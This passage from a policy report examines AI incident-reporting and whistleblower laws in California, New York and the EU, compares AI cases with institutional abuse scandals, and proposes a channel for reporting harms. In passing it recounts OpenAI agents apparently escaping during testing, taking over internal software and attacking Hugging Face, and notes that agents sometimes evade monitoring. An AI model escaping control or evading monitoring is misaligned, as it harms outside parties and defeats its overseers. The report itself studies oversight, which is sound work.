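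The law does even less for users. Anyone can report an incident to the state, but the office must review only developers' reports and may ignore the public's. The mother in Utah who said ChatGPT had told her son to stop taking his medication would have had to explain why this was a critical safety incident, which it almost certainly was not. Complaints from more families would not have helped, because the catastrophic threshold applies to a single incident, so a chatbot that injured 60 people in separate conversations might never reach it.

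The limit on computing power leaves another gap, because SB 53 encourages but does not require developers to report incidents involving less powerful models. Kyla Guru, who works on cyber threats at Anthropic, told a legislative hearing in August that one of the models in her company's hacking incidents was not a frontier model. Her testimony, in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2026), raised the question of whether lawmakers should lower the threshold.

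### Which employees SB 53 protects

SB 53 lets employees warn the state earlier than it requires their companies to. It protects reports from a "covered employee" who has reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, even if no one has been hurt yet. She may also report that the company has broken SB 53. She can report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager with authority over her, or a covered colleague with the power to investigate or fix the problem. The law does not list journalists or outside evaluators such as METR.

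Under SB 53, a covered employee is one responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. That probably includes researchers like Tomek Korbak, who helped investigate the Hugging Face breach, but not an engineer who maintains office software and notices that an agent has taken it over. Earlier drafts included some contractors and unpaid advisers. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reported that late amendments narrowed who was eligible and weakened safeguards that critics wanted. Legislators amended the bill on September 5, 2025, according to *SB 53* (Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, 2025), and Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on September 29. The technology industry also lobbied to weaken other parts of the bill, according to *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*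 (Winshell, 2025).

An older California law protects nearly all employees who report a violation of any law to the government or inside their company, and SB 53 leaves that protection in place, so "illusion" is a little too strong. Since SB 53 also requires large developers to follow their own published safety frameworks, the software engineer could safely report that her employer had broken a promise in its framework. She would have much less protection if she reported a danger that the framework did not mention, which gives companies a reason to promise less.

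Whether a covered employee has reasonable cause depends on what she knows. Someone who has seen only the July 5 takeover has much weaker grounds for fearing a catastrophe than someone who also knows about the message board and the scanning. A company that keeps reports in separate departments therefore weakens the legal position of employees who might warn about the incidents.

Large developers must also run a channel through which covered employees can report such dangers anonymously. The employee gets a monthly update on the investigation, which is more than OpenAI promises in its own policy for safety concerns. At least once a quarter, the company must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors, except any accused of wrongdoing in a report.

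This part of SB 53 is the most likely to bring three reports together, because the same directors should see all of them. But a company that shared reports on the last day of each quarter would have given its directors the first two on June 30 and the third on September 30, eleven weeks after the attack ended.

### California's first year of enforcement

California had published no count of critical safety incidents by early December 2026. Cal OES takes reports through a portal on its *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page, which lists no totals. Starting January 1, 2027, it must produce annual summaries, and the attorney general must do the same for reports from employees. At the August hearing, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said it was unclear whether any company was complying with the law. She thought its definitions left "gaping holes" in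 what the state could learn about a serious cyberattack.

In September the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI might have broken SB 53 by releasing models without risk assessments it had committed to publish, including assessments of loss-of-control risk (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*). Only the attorney general can sue for penalties under the law, and they cannot exceed $1 million per violation. A fine of that size would hardly matter to a company with OpenAI's revenue, although the publicity might.

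California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI on November 16, but the caption of his office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws rather than SB 53. Bonta alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped in the weeks before the attack. He had served a subpoena on the company in late September, according to his office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). CyberScoop's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (2026) reports that he now accuses the company of answering his subpoenas with little more than public information and redacted messages, and of withholding the full list of incidents it knows about. No court has tested these allegations. But if SB 53 had required reports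 of near misses, the state would already have had much of the information it requested.

In August, a month after the breach, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law the company had opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report by Ziosi and colleagues (2026), also concludes that California needs to make sure companies report enough about serious incidents.

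### New York's RAISE Act

New York and Illinois have passed similar laws, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025. As of December 2026, it was due to take effect on January 1, 2027.

The main advantage of New York's RAISE Act over SB 53 is speed. A large developer must report an incident within 72 hours of determining that one has occurred. For the July 5 takeover, a report would have been due by about July 8, three days before the attack. But the takeover would probably not have counted as an incident. The version that legislators passed in June 2025 covered a model acting on its own in a way that gave clear evidence of a greater risk of critical harm, even if it had not yet hurt anyone, but later amendments brought the act's definitions much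 closer to California's.

New York protects whistleblowers better, through an older labor law that isn't specific to AI. The law covers workers who reasonably believe that their employer's activity poses a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. It applies whatever their job, and they don't have to show that the activity is illegal or expect it to cause 50 casualties. An employee in New York who reported the July 5 takeover would therefore have had a better claim to protection than a colleague in San Francisco. But the law would not have required anyone to connect her report with the earlier ones.

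### The European Union's rules

Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents without undue delay to the AI Office, part of the European Commission. An incident is serious if it kills even one person or seriously harms their health, seriously harms property or the environment, causes lasting disruption to critical infrastructure, or violates fundamental rights. The Commission gained the power to fine these developers in August 2026.

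The AI Act has a separate reporting duty for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. Wei and Heim find its definition of an incident somewhat ambiguous. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that the EU had postponed the act's duties for high-risk systems until December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the system.

A voluntary code of practice supplies deadlines for the general-purpose models. Companies that sign it, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, agree to send a first report within these periods:

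| Incident | Days to report |
|---|---|
| Serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 |
| Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 |
| Death | 10 |
| Other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment | 15 |

If the July 5 takeover was a serious cybersecurity breach, OpenAI would have had to report it by July 10, one day before the attack. But OpenAI could have argued that a breach of its own internal software was not serious enough. It could also have pointed out that the AI Act excludes research and testing on models before they reach the market. The code therefore comes closer than SB 53 to passing the test, but it probably would not have brought all three warnings to the AI Office.

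The code is more useful for harm to users. Signatories agree to look for serious incidents in news and police reports, social media and research, and to tell users and others how to report them. The code also counts serious harm to mental health as a serious incident. If three families described the same dangerous advice from a chatbot, their complaints could lead the company to investigate, and then to report to the AI Office if it found that the chatbot had probably contributed to the harm. The company would still decide whether the complaints were related.

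Employees can report suspected violations of the AI Act directly to the AI Office. In November 2025 it opened an online tool that lets people report anonymously and answer follow-up questions. The follow-up questions make an anonymous report much more useful than a single letter, because the office can ask whether the reporter has heard of similar events.

Since August 2, 2026, the EU's Whistleblower Directive has protected people who report violations of the AI Act. The directive dates from 2019, and member countries carry it out through their own laws. It covers current and former workers, contractors and job applicants who have reasonable grounds to believe what they report. Organizations with 50 or more workers must have an internal channel, acknowledge a report within seven days and give feedback within three months. The directive is mainly useful to people working in Europe, so it would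 probably not help an OpenAI engineer in San Francisco.

The AI Office receives reports from both companies and their employees. If its staff compare these reports, it is better placed than the California office to notice that an employee's warning resembles two incidents her company had described as minor.

### Dangers that are still legal

The Whistleblower Directive covers breaches of EU law, including suspected and likely ones. Most American whistleblower laws that apply to private companies are also about lawbreaking. That makes sense in banking, where detailed rules already forbid most of what an employee would want to report, but AI has few such rules. No general American law requires enough monitoring when a company tests a model that is good at hacking. An employee who warned about inadequate monitoring in May 2026 might have been right, but she could not have named a law the company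 was breaking.

In comments on the *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, Bullock and Arnold (2025) recommend protecting anyone who reasonably believes they are reporting a "substantial and specific danger to public health or safety", a standard that already applies to federal employees. Another option is to protect employees who report violations of their company's own safety policies, but Bullock and Arnold warn that this would discourage companies from adopting strict policies.

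The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which US Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, would apply that standard to AI companies and extend it to cover dangers to national security. It would protect reports made inside the company as well as to the government, and would stop companies from forcing employees into private arbitration. In June 2026, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections, which also cover contractors, as an amendment to the annual defense bill. Congress had not passed either by August 20, when Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) published *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*. A bipartisan draft called the Great American AI Act also contains whistleblower protections.

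Grassley's bill would have protected the employee who reported the July 5 takeover well, because she would not have needed to predict a catastrophe or identify a crime. But it would only have protected her from retaliation. It would not have required whoever received her report to look for the other two.

A New York City proposal would go beyond protecting whistleblowers and pay them a reward. The best-known American model is the Securities and Exchange Commission's program, which pays 10% to 30% of the money it collects in cases with penalties above $1 million. A similar percentage would achieve little under current AI laws. The maximum fine for a first violation of the RAISE Act is $1 million, so even a 30% reward could not exceed $300,000. Daniel Kokotajlo risked far more than that, nearly $2 million in shares, when he refused to sign OpenAI's exit agreement, according to Sayidali and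 colleagues. Rewards based on fines also favor the person whose report finally proves the case, while people who supplied earlier evidence might get nothing.

### Trade secrets, overload and bad faith

AI companies have secrets worth protecting, and an employee who reports a dangerous model may have to describe how it works. Bullock and Arnold propose a secure government hotline with clear rules for handling what it receives. SB 53 partly does this by exempting reports from the state's public records law and requiring officials to consider trade secrets before sharing them. These protections strengthen the case for letting employees speak to the government, but they make patterns harder for outsiders to see. The state's annual summaries will combine incidents and leave out names, so three incidents at one company could look the same as one incident at each of three companies.

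Another objection is that a lower threshold would flood the government with trivial reports. Critics of mandatory child abuse reporting have a similar fear about that system. Wei and Heim agree that a threshold can be too low to be useful. But the number of reports about misbehaving agents would probably be manageable. If ten times as many cases as the 44 that METR has documented happened in one year, the government would receive fewer than nine reports a week. Complaints from chatbot users could be far more numerous and would need a different threshold.

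A narrow threshold also causes problems, because companies learn to stay just outside it. Some states' breach notification laws once exempted stolen data if it was encrypted, and companies did not report thefts even when the thieves had also taken the key. Wei and Heim cite research finding that consumer complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1% in states that closed this loophole.

Companies also worry that an employee who expects to lose her job will invent a danger to protect herself. SB 53 requires reasonable cause for a report to the government, so an invented danger would not qualify. It requires only good faith for a report through the anonymous internal channel. The lower standard is sensible because a mistaken report does less damage if it stays inside the company.

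The harder case is an employee who makes an honest report but has also broken a rule. Under SB 53, she must first show that her report probably contributed to her dismissal. The company must then prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have fired her even without the report. Suppose the evidence makes this 70% likely. The company would win under the usual civil standard of more than 50%, but would lose if the court took "clear and convincing" to mean about 75%. Some employees will win cases they should have lost. California accepted that risk because the company holds most of the evidence about why it fired someone, and colleagues deciding whether to report the same problem will consider what happened to those who reported it earlier.

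## What the cases share and how an AI harm channel could be built

A law can protect an employee who reports a danger, but somebody still has to connect the report with earlier ones and decide what to do. Institutions have failed to do this for very different lengths of time before taking effective action, meaning the first step that stopped the harm or began an investigation that could stop it.

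| Case | First known warning | Time to effective action | Where reports stopped | Failure | Who forced action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larry Nassar | 1997–98 | 18 or 19 years | Coaches, Michigan State, USA Gymnastics, the FBI | Normalized, siloed | Former gymnasts and a newspaper |
| John Smyth | 1979 | 38 years | Men connected with the camps, later church officials | Normalized, concealed | A television broadcast |
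| Bill Kenneally | 1985 | 27 years | Waterford police | Dismissed, normalized | A victim who came forward in 2012 |
| Rotherham | From 1997 | About 16 years | Police and senior council staff | Dismissed | A newspaper |
| GPT-4o's flattery | Shortly before release in April 2025 | Days | The decision to release | Normalized, siloed | OpenAI, after the release |
| Grok's sexualized images | By December 28, 2025 | 11 days to a partial block | X's handling of complaints | Dismissed, by one victim's account | Public outcry and regulators |
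| Tumbler Ridge | June 2025 | None before the shooting, eight months later | OpenAI's reviewers or managers | Below the action threshold, or dismissed if the lawsuits are right | The shooting |
| Hugging Face breach | Late May 2026 | Seven or eight weeks | On-call staff and incident responders | Normalized, siloed | OpenAI's responders, after another alert |

In all eight cases, the people who judged the early warnings could set them aside without anyone checking their decision. Connecting the reports would have helped most with Nassar and with OpenAI's agents, because most people who received a report knew only some of the facts. It would have changed much less elsewhere. The people who dealt with Smyth, Kenneally and the Rotherham girls already had plenty of evidence. Those cases needed someone with the power to overrule a decision to do nothing.

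The AI companies seem to have acted on complaints much faster than the older institutions, partly because their products are new. ChatGPT appeared only in 2022, so no complaint about it could have waited 20 years. A short delay can also allow a lot of harm, because a chatbot can do in a week what would take a person decades, as Grok did with sexualized images.

### Where the comparison fails

AI companies usually hold a record of the harm. The police in Waterford would have had to search a house for Kenneally's photographs, while OpenAI can search its own servers. This makes it harder to excuse a company for not looking, but it also leaves the company in control of evidence that outsiders need.

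An AI company could also receive far more reports than any headmaster has. If one in 100,000 of ChatGPT's 700 million weekly users in 2025 had reported a harm each week, OpenAI would have received 7,000 reports a week. A person who spent ten minutes on each could read 240 in a 40-hour week, so the first reading alone would take about 30 people, which OpenAI could afford.

Copies of a chatbot also share their faults. Suppose a user complains that a chatbot told him to stop taking his medicine, and a tester gets the same advice. The company then knows that the fault exists and that anyone using that version might get the same advice. It needs more complaints to learn how common and how harmful the fault is, whereas a second complaint about a coach mainly helps to establish whether the first is true. Because chatbots' answers vary, a fault that the tester can't reproduce may still be real. Companies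 also replace their models often, so a year-old complaint may be about one that nobody uses now.

Abusers usually lie, and they may choose victims because nobody will believe them. AI agents sometimes evade monitoring, but staff can read their logs and rerun the agents. A company can also pause a chatbot on weaker evidence than a school needs to fire a coach, because the pause doesn't end anyone's career. The risk of acting wrongly in Tumbler Ridge is closer to that in the older cases, because calling the police can seriously harm an innocent user.

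Finally, the comparison includes only four AI cases, and three concern OpenAI. One reason is that more information about OpenAI is public. The company has published its whistleblowing policy and accounts of the April update and the breach, and journalists and plaintiffs have added a good deal of information. A company that disclosed nothing might have a worse record and still be missing from the comparison.

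### Pilots who report their own mistakes

In December 1974, TWA Flight 514 hit a mountaintop on its way to Dulles airport, near Washington, after the crew misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control. Six weeks earlier, another airline's crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. That airline told its own pilots, but there was no system for telling pilots at other airlines, according to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026). Similarly, when an AI company quietly repairs a flaw in its own model, its competitors don't learn that their models may have the same flaw.

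According to NASA, the crash led the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American regulator, to set up the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA runs so that reporters stay anonymous and more of them come forward.

ASRS offers pilots only limited immunity. According to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*, a pilot who accidentally breaks a rule can avoid a fine or suspension by reporting it to NASA within ten days, though the FAA may still record the violation. Deliberate violations, crimes and accidents do not qualify, nor do pilots the FAA has found in violation during the previous five years.

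Two analysts screen each report within five working days. They combine reports of the same event into one record and may call the reporter with questions. NASA returns a strip from the form as proof that the person reported, then removes all names and destroys the originals. If a report describes a hazard, NASA alerts someone who can fix it. After an alert about a taxiway at Los Angeles airport, an airport official promised to enlarge a painted X and move it closer to the runway edge.

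In February 2026 the system received 8,846 reports and issued 36 alerts, about one for every 250 reports. Pilots and crews will report mistakes and hazards to an agency that can't punish them. NASA calls the number of crashes this reporting has prevented "unknowable".

AI companies could copy only some of this. Immunity is valuable to pilots because the FAA can suspend the license they need to work. AI engineers have no such license, so a regulator has little punishment to waive, and their employers would have to promise not to punish them for reporting. Deleting names from reports works well for finding confusing taxiways, but it would hide the fact that five complaints were about the same doctor. An AI channel could remove the reporter's name but should keep the product, the model version and the name of anyone accused.

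The system also has no power to correct a hazard, and a recent collision shows how much that can matter. On January 29, 2025, an Army helicopter and an airliner collided near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing all 67 people aboard. The aviation magazine Flying reported more than 15,000 near misses between helicopters and commercial airplanes there from October 2021 to December 2024, about a dozen a day. Jennifer Homendy, who chairs the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), said her investigators got the data from a voluntary reporting system that the FAA "could have used any time", according to FlightGlobal.

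Local air traffic controllers and helicopter operators had also warned the FAA directly about the area, but the agency did not act on their recommendations, according to the NTSB's *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington*. Controllers there often relied on helicopter pilots to keep clear of airplanes by sight. Homendy (2026), in *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision*, explains that because this had worked so many times, a controller would find it harder to notice when it was failing. NASA's engineers had become used to damaged seals in much the same way.

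The NTSB's *Midair Collision PSA Airlines Bombardier CRJ700 Airplane and Sikorsky UH-60 Military Helicopter* lists the FAA's failure to review the data and act on recommendations among the probable causes. The board asked for a public database of close encounters, prompt notice to the people involved in them, and an outside audit of how control towers share safety data. But it can only recommend changes, and by September 2026 it had judged 11 of the FAA's 33 responses unacceptable, according to Ryan's *NTSB* (2026).

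### Holding a report until a second one arrives

Immunity reassures people who fear punishment for their own mistakes, but it does little for someone who is afraid of being the only accuser. To address that fear, Ayres and Unkovic (2012), in *Information Escrows*, propose an "allegation escrow". An accuser gives a report to a trusted outsider, who keeps it sealed until a second person accuses the same man, and then forwards both reports. When they report, neither accuser knows whether anyone else has. Unless they have colluded, the second report can't be a copy of the first, which makes the pair much stronger evidence.

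Ayres and Unkovic simulated professors who had each harassed between one and four students. They assumed that 10% of victims would make the first complaint openly. They also assumed that if an escrow existed, 5% of those victims would use it instead, and so would 15% of the victims who would otherwise have kept silent.

| Students harassed | Chance of investigation without escrow | Chance with escrow | Sealed reports that never match |
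|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0% | 9.5% | 100% |
| 2 | 19.0% | 20.1% | 86% |
| 3 | 27.1% | 30.7% | 74% |
| 4 | 34.4% | 40.7% | 64% |

Overall, the chance that a harasser would face an investigation rose from 27.3% to 31.2%. This benefit is modest, and it disappeared under some assumptions. When the escrow required three reports instead of two, 97% of reports never matched, and harassers were slightly safer than with no escrow at all. Harassers were also slightly safer when 70% of victims were willing to complain openly, because the escrow then mostly delayed reports that the university would have received anyway. Ayres and Unkovic chose their percentages after informally asking professors and students, so the simulation suggests when an escrow might help but can't be used to estimate how much.

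Callisto, a nonprofit, has tried the idea at American colleges. Its first version sent matched reports of sexual assault to the college. *Finding Safety in Numbers with Secure Allegation Escrows* (2018) says that survivors who visited Callisto's website were five times as likely to report as those who did not, and that the average delay before reporting fell from 11 months to 4. Callisto's *Revolutionizing Support for Survivors of Sexual Assault* says six times as likely. These figures are weak evidence that the escrow caused the difference, since students already thinking about reporting are more likely to visit such a site.

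Callisto ended its partnerships with colleges in 2019. Its chief executive, Tracy DeTomasi, told Arrieta and Crivellini Eger (2026) that "schools are part of the problem" and cited Michigan State's handling of Nassar. Now, when two reports match, a counselor contacts each survivor separately and explains her options. This protects survivors from a hostile college, but if they decide not to go further, the college may never learn that two people have named the same student.

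Callisto reports that 15% of entries in a two-year pilot produced a match, and that some matches involved people on different coasts, whom no single college could have connected. An outside directory of campus programs rates the evidence for the service as "Emerging" (Culture of Respect's *Callisto Vault*). Assailants often enter their own social media names, so the counselor must first check that each report is genuine.

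An escrow also has to last long enough for a second person to come forward. In September 2024 Callisto ran short of money and stopped opening new accounts. It said it would have to delete survivors' records if it closed and no other organization took over the technology. Donors rescued it about two months later.

At an AI company, an escrow might suit an employee who thinks a manager is pressing staff to soften test results but who won't report it alone. It would work very badly for a warning like the one OpenAI's responders received on June 27, because the test would keep running while the report stayed sealed. In a small team, the manager might also guess who had reported. Faults are harder to match than names, since two employees can describe the same fault in different words. For complaints from the public, a threshold of two matching reports might be far too low. Ayres and Unkovic think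 an escrow for drug side effects would need a much higher number.

### Twelve reports in six queues

Most complaints from chatbot users accuse no particular person, so the company can't match them by name and has to notice when one kind of complaint becomes more common. Suppose six teams, such as customer support, legal and security, each keep their own queue. Each team averages one complaint every two weeks about the chatbot discouraging someone from taking medicine. This week, each team gets two such complaints.

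Statisticians often judge such counts with the Poisson distribution. It applies when reports arrive independently of one another and at a steady average rate. If the average is λ, the chance of getting exactly *k* reports is

*P(k) = e^(−λ) × λ^k ÷ k!*

where *e* is about 2.718 and *k!* means *k* × (*k* − 1) × … × 1. With an average of 0.5, there is a 61% chance of no reports in a week and a 30% chance of one, which leaves 9% for two or more. Each team has a week like this four or five times a year and sees no reason to worry. An alarm set at two reports would be a nuisance, because at least one of the six queues would set it off in 43% of weeks.

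The total across the six queues also follows a Poisson distribution, with an average of 3. The chance of 12 or more is about 7 in 100,000, so luck alone would produce such a week about once in 270 years.

| Who is looking | Expected reports | Actual reports | Chance of at least that many |
|---|---|---|---|
| One team | 0.5 | 2 | 9% |
| Someone who sees all six queues | 3 | 12 | 0.007% |

Real complaints are often not independent. If every harmed user writes to three teams, the 12 reports come from only four people. When normally one person a week complains, chance would produce four or more in a week about 2% of the time, or roughly once a year, which deserves a look but is hardly an emergency. A news story can also prompt many people to report old harms in the same week, and the normal rate will rise as the product gains users. Whoever counts the reports therefore has to recognize duplicates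 and keep the expected rate up to date. A shared reference number on standardized flaw reports would make duplicates easier to recognize.

A company that tracks 1,000 kinds of harm this way would get a false alarm at the 7-in-100,000 level about every 14 weeks, which is tolerable. It should also watch each queue separately, because combining them can hide a problem. If one team gets four complaints and the others get two between them, the total of six is fairly ordinary, with a chance of about 8%, but four in a single queue has a chance of only about 0.2%.

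### A channel for an AI company

No AI company is known to have tested a complete channel of the kind these cases suggest. The evidence for its parts comes mostly from other fields, and some of it is thin.

| Part | Failure it answers | Main cost | Evidence that it helps |
|---|---|---|---|
| One case record across teams | Siloed reports | Loss of privacy, staff to match reports | Moderate |
| Rechecking closed reports when a new one arrives | Normalized reports | Repeated work, renewed suspicion of innocent people | Weak |
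| A named owner | Cases that everyone thinks someone else has | Delay if the owner has too many | Weak |
| A deadline and a reply | Silence that people mistake for action | Hasty decisions | Moderate for deadlines, weak for replies |
| A route around the accused manager | Reports dismissed by the people they threaten | More bad-faith reports to senior staff | Weak |
| Outside review | Dismissal and concealment | Money, risk of leaks | Mixed |
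| Published outcomes | Neglect that outsiders can't see | Embarrassment, pressure to improve figures cosmetically | Weak |

The case record should begin when someone submits a report, before anyone at the company has judged it. The reporter gets a number at once, so a manager who rejects the report can't hide that it was made. The lack of such a number could have alerted church leaders that the police had not recorded Smyth's crimes. Reports from staff, users and monitoring software would all go into the same record, and software could suggest which ones belong together. Because a central file of private conversations could attract thieves and curious staff, most staff should see only summaries, and the company should log who opens a transcript. The studies of doctors and of Chicago police officers are good evidence that combined complaints predict further trouble, but they did not test whether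 combining complaints reduces harm, so the evidence for doing it is only moderate.

When a new report matches old ones, someone other than the person who closed the old ones should read them all together, because a responder who decided in June that network scanning was harmless will find it hard to change that view in July. The reviewer should not count reports that an inquiry has shown to be false. An analyst in West Yorkshire searched old police files for missed victims of exploitation, so the method is practical, but nobody has measured how much harm such searches prevent.

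Each record needs one owner, who keeps it until another named person accepts it. The Nassar case is a strong argument for this, but FBI agents seldom followed the later rule on confirming transfers. The software should therefore block a transfer until the new owner accepts it, so that compliance doesn't depend on busy people remembering the rule. If a record concerns a dangerous test, its owner must also be able to stop the test without asking the team whose schedule would suffer.

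Deadlines should depend on the danger. OpenAI's 30 minutes is sensible for agents that may be attacking someone, and NASA's five working days would be reasonable for the first reading of most complaints. The FBI's newer tip system offers some evidence that software can help people meet deadlines. To discourage hasty rejections, a deadline should count as met only when the report's owner has written down a reason a reviewer can check. The reply should tell the reporter what the company did, or at least that a person has read the report. People who hear nothing are unlikely to write again when the harm continues.

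Nobody named in a report should be able to handle it or learn who sent it. At an AI company, a report about a vice president could go to a board committee, but one about the chief executive may need to go to a regulator. Plenty of evidence shows that reports fail when they go to the accused person's friends. It is much less certain that a separate route gets better results, because few institutions publish enough to allow a comparison.

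The outside reviewer should choose which cases to read. If a company has wrongly closed 5% of its reports, a random sample of 60 closed cases has a 95% chance of including at least one of them. A company that picks the sample can easily leave them out. The reviewer also needs permission to ask how staff handled a warning, which OpenAI left out of the agreement for the Hugging Face investigation. Outsiders have a mixed record. Alexis Jay found what Rotherham's council had missed or ignored, but Ofsted's inspectors had failed to find it, and the NTSB has struggled to get the FAA to act. A reviewer's findings should therefore go to a body that can compel a response, which would require stronger legal reporting duties than California's.

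The company should publish how many reports it received, investigated, upheld and reopened, how long it took to handle them, and how often the reviewer disagreed with a decision to close a report. The last figure is the hardest to improve without handling reports better. Someone could identify a reporter from the figures for a small category, so the company would sometimes have to combine categories. Publication might also discourage companies from looking for problems, since the company that looks hardest will report the most.

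The company also needs separate thresholds for inquiry and punishment, as the coach's school did. An inquiry into a user's complaint might begin with an hour of testing and a request to read the transcript.

At OpenAI in July 2026, this channel would have shown all three early warnings to the person deciding whether to resume testing. The agents might still have found another way out later, but resuming would have been much harder to defend. In the Tumbler Ridge case, the record might have changed nothing, because OpenAI's staff already had the messages together and disagreed about what to do. An outside reviewer with authority to order a referral might have helped, if one could have read the case quickly enough.

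The channel would have been least effective against the men who protected Smyth, because people determined to hide a report will avoid any system that keeps a copy. That is a good reason to let reporters, including users and former employees, open a record themselves and send a copy outside the company.

A company could test whether the channel works by introducing it for some products before others and comparing how long serious faults last. It could also send test reports through its own system, such as an invented complaint split among three teams, and see whether anyone connects the parts. The testers would have to make sure that no invented threat reached the police. Test reports would take up some of the reviewers' time, but they would show how often the channel misses a warning when nothing has yet gone wrong, which no inquiry into a past scandal can do.
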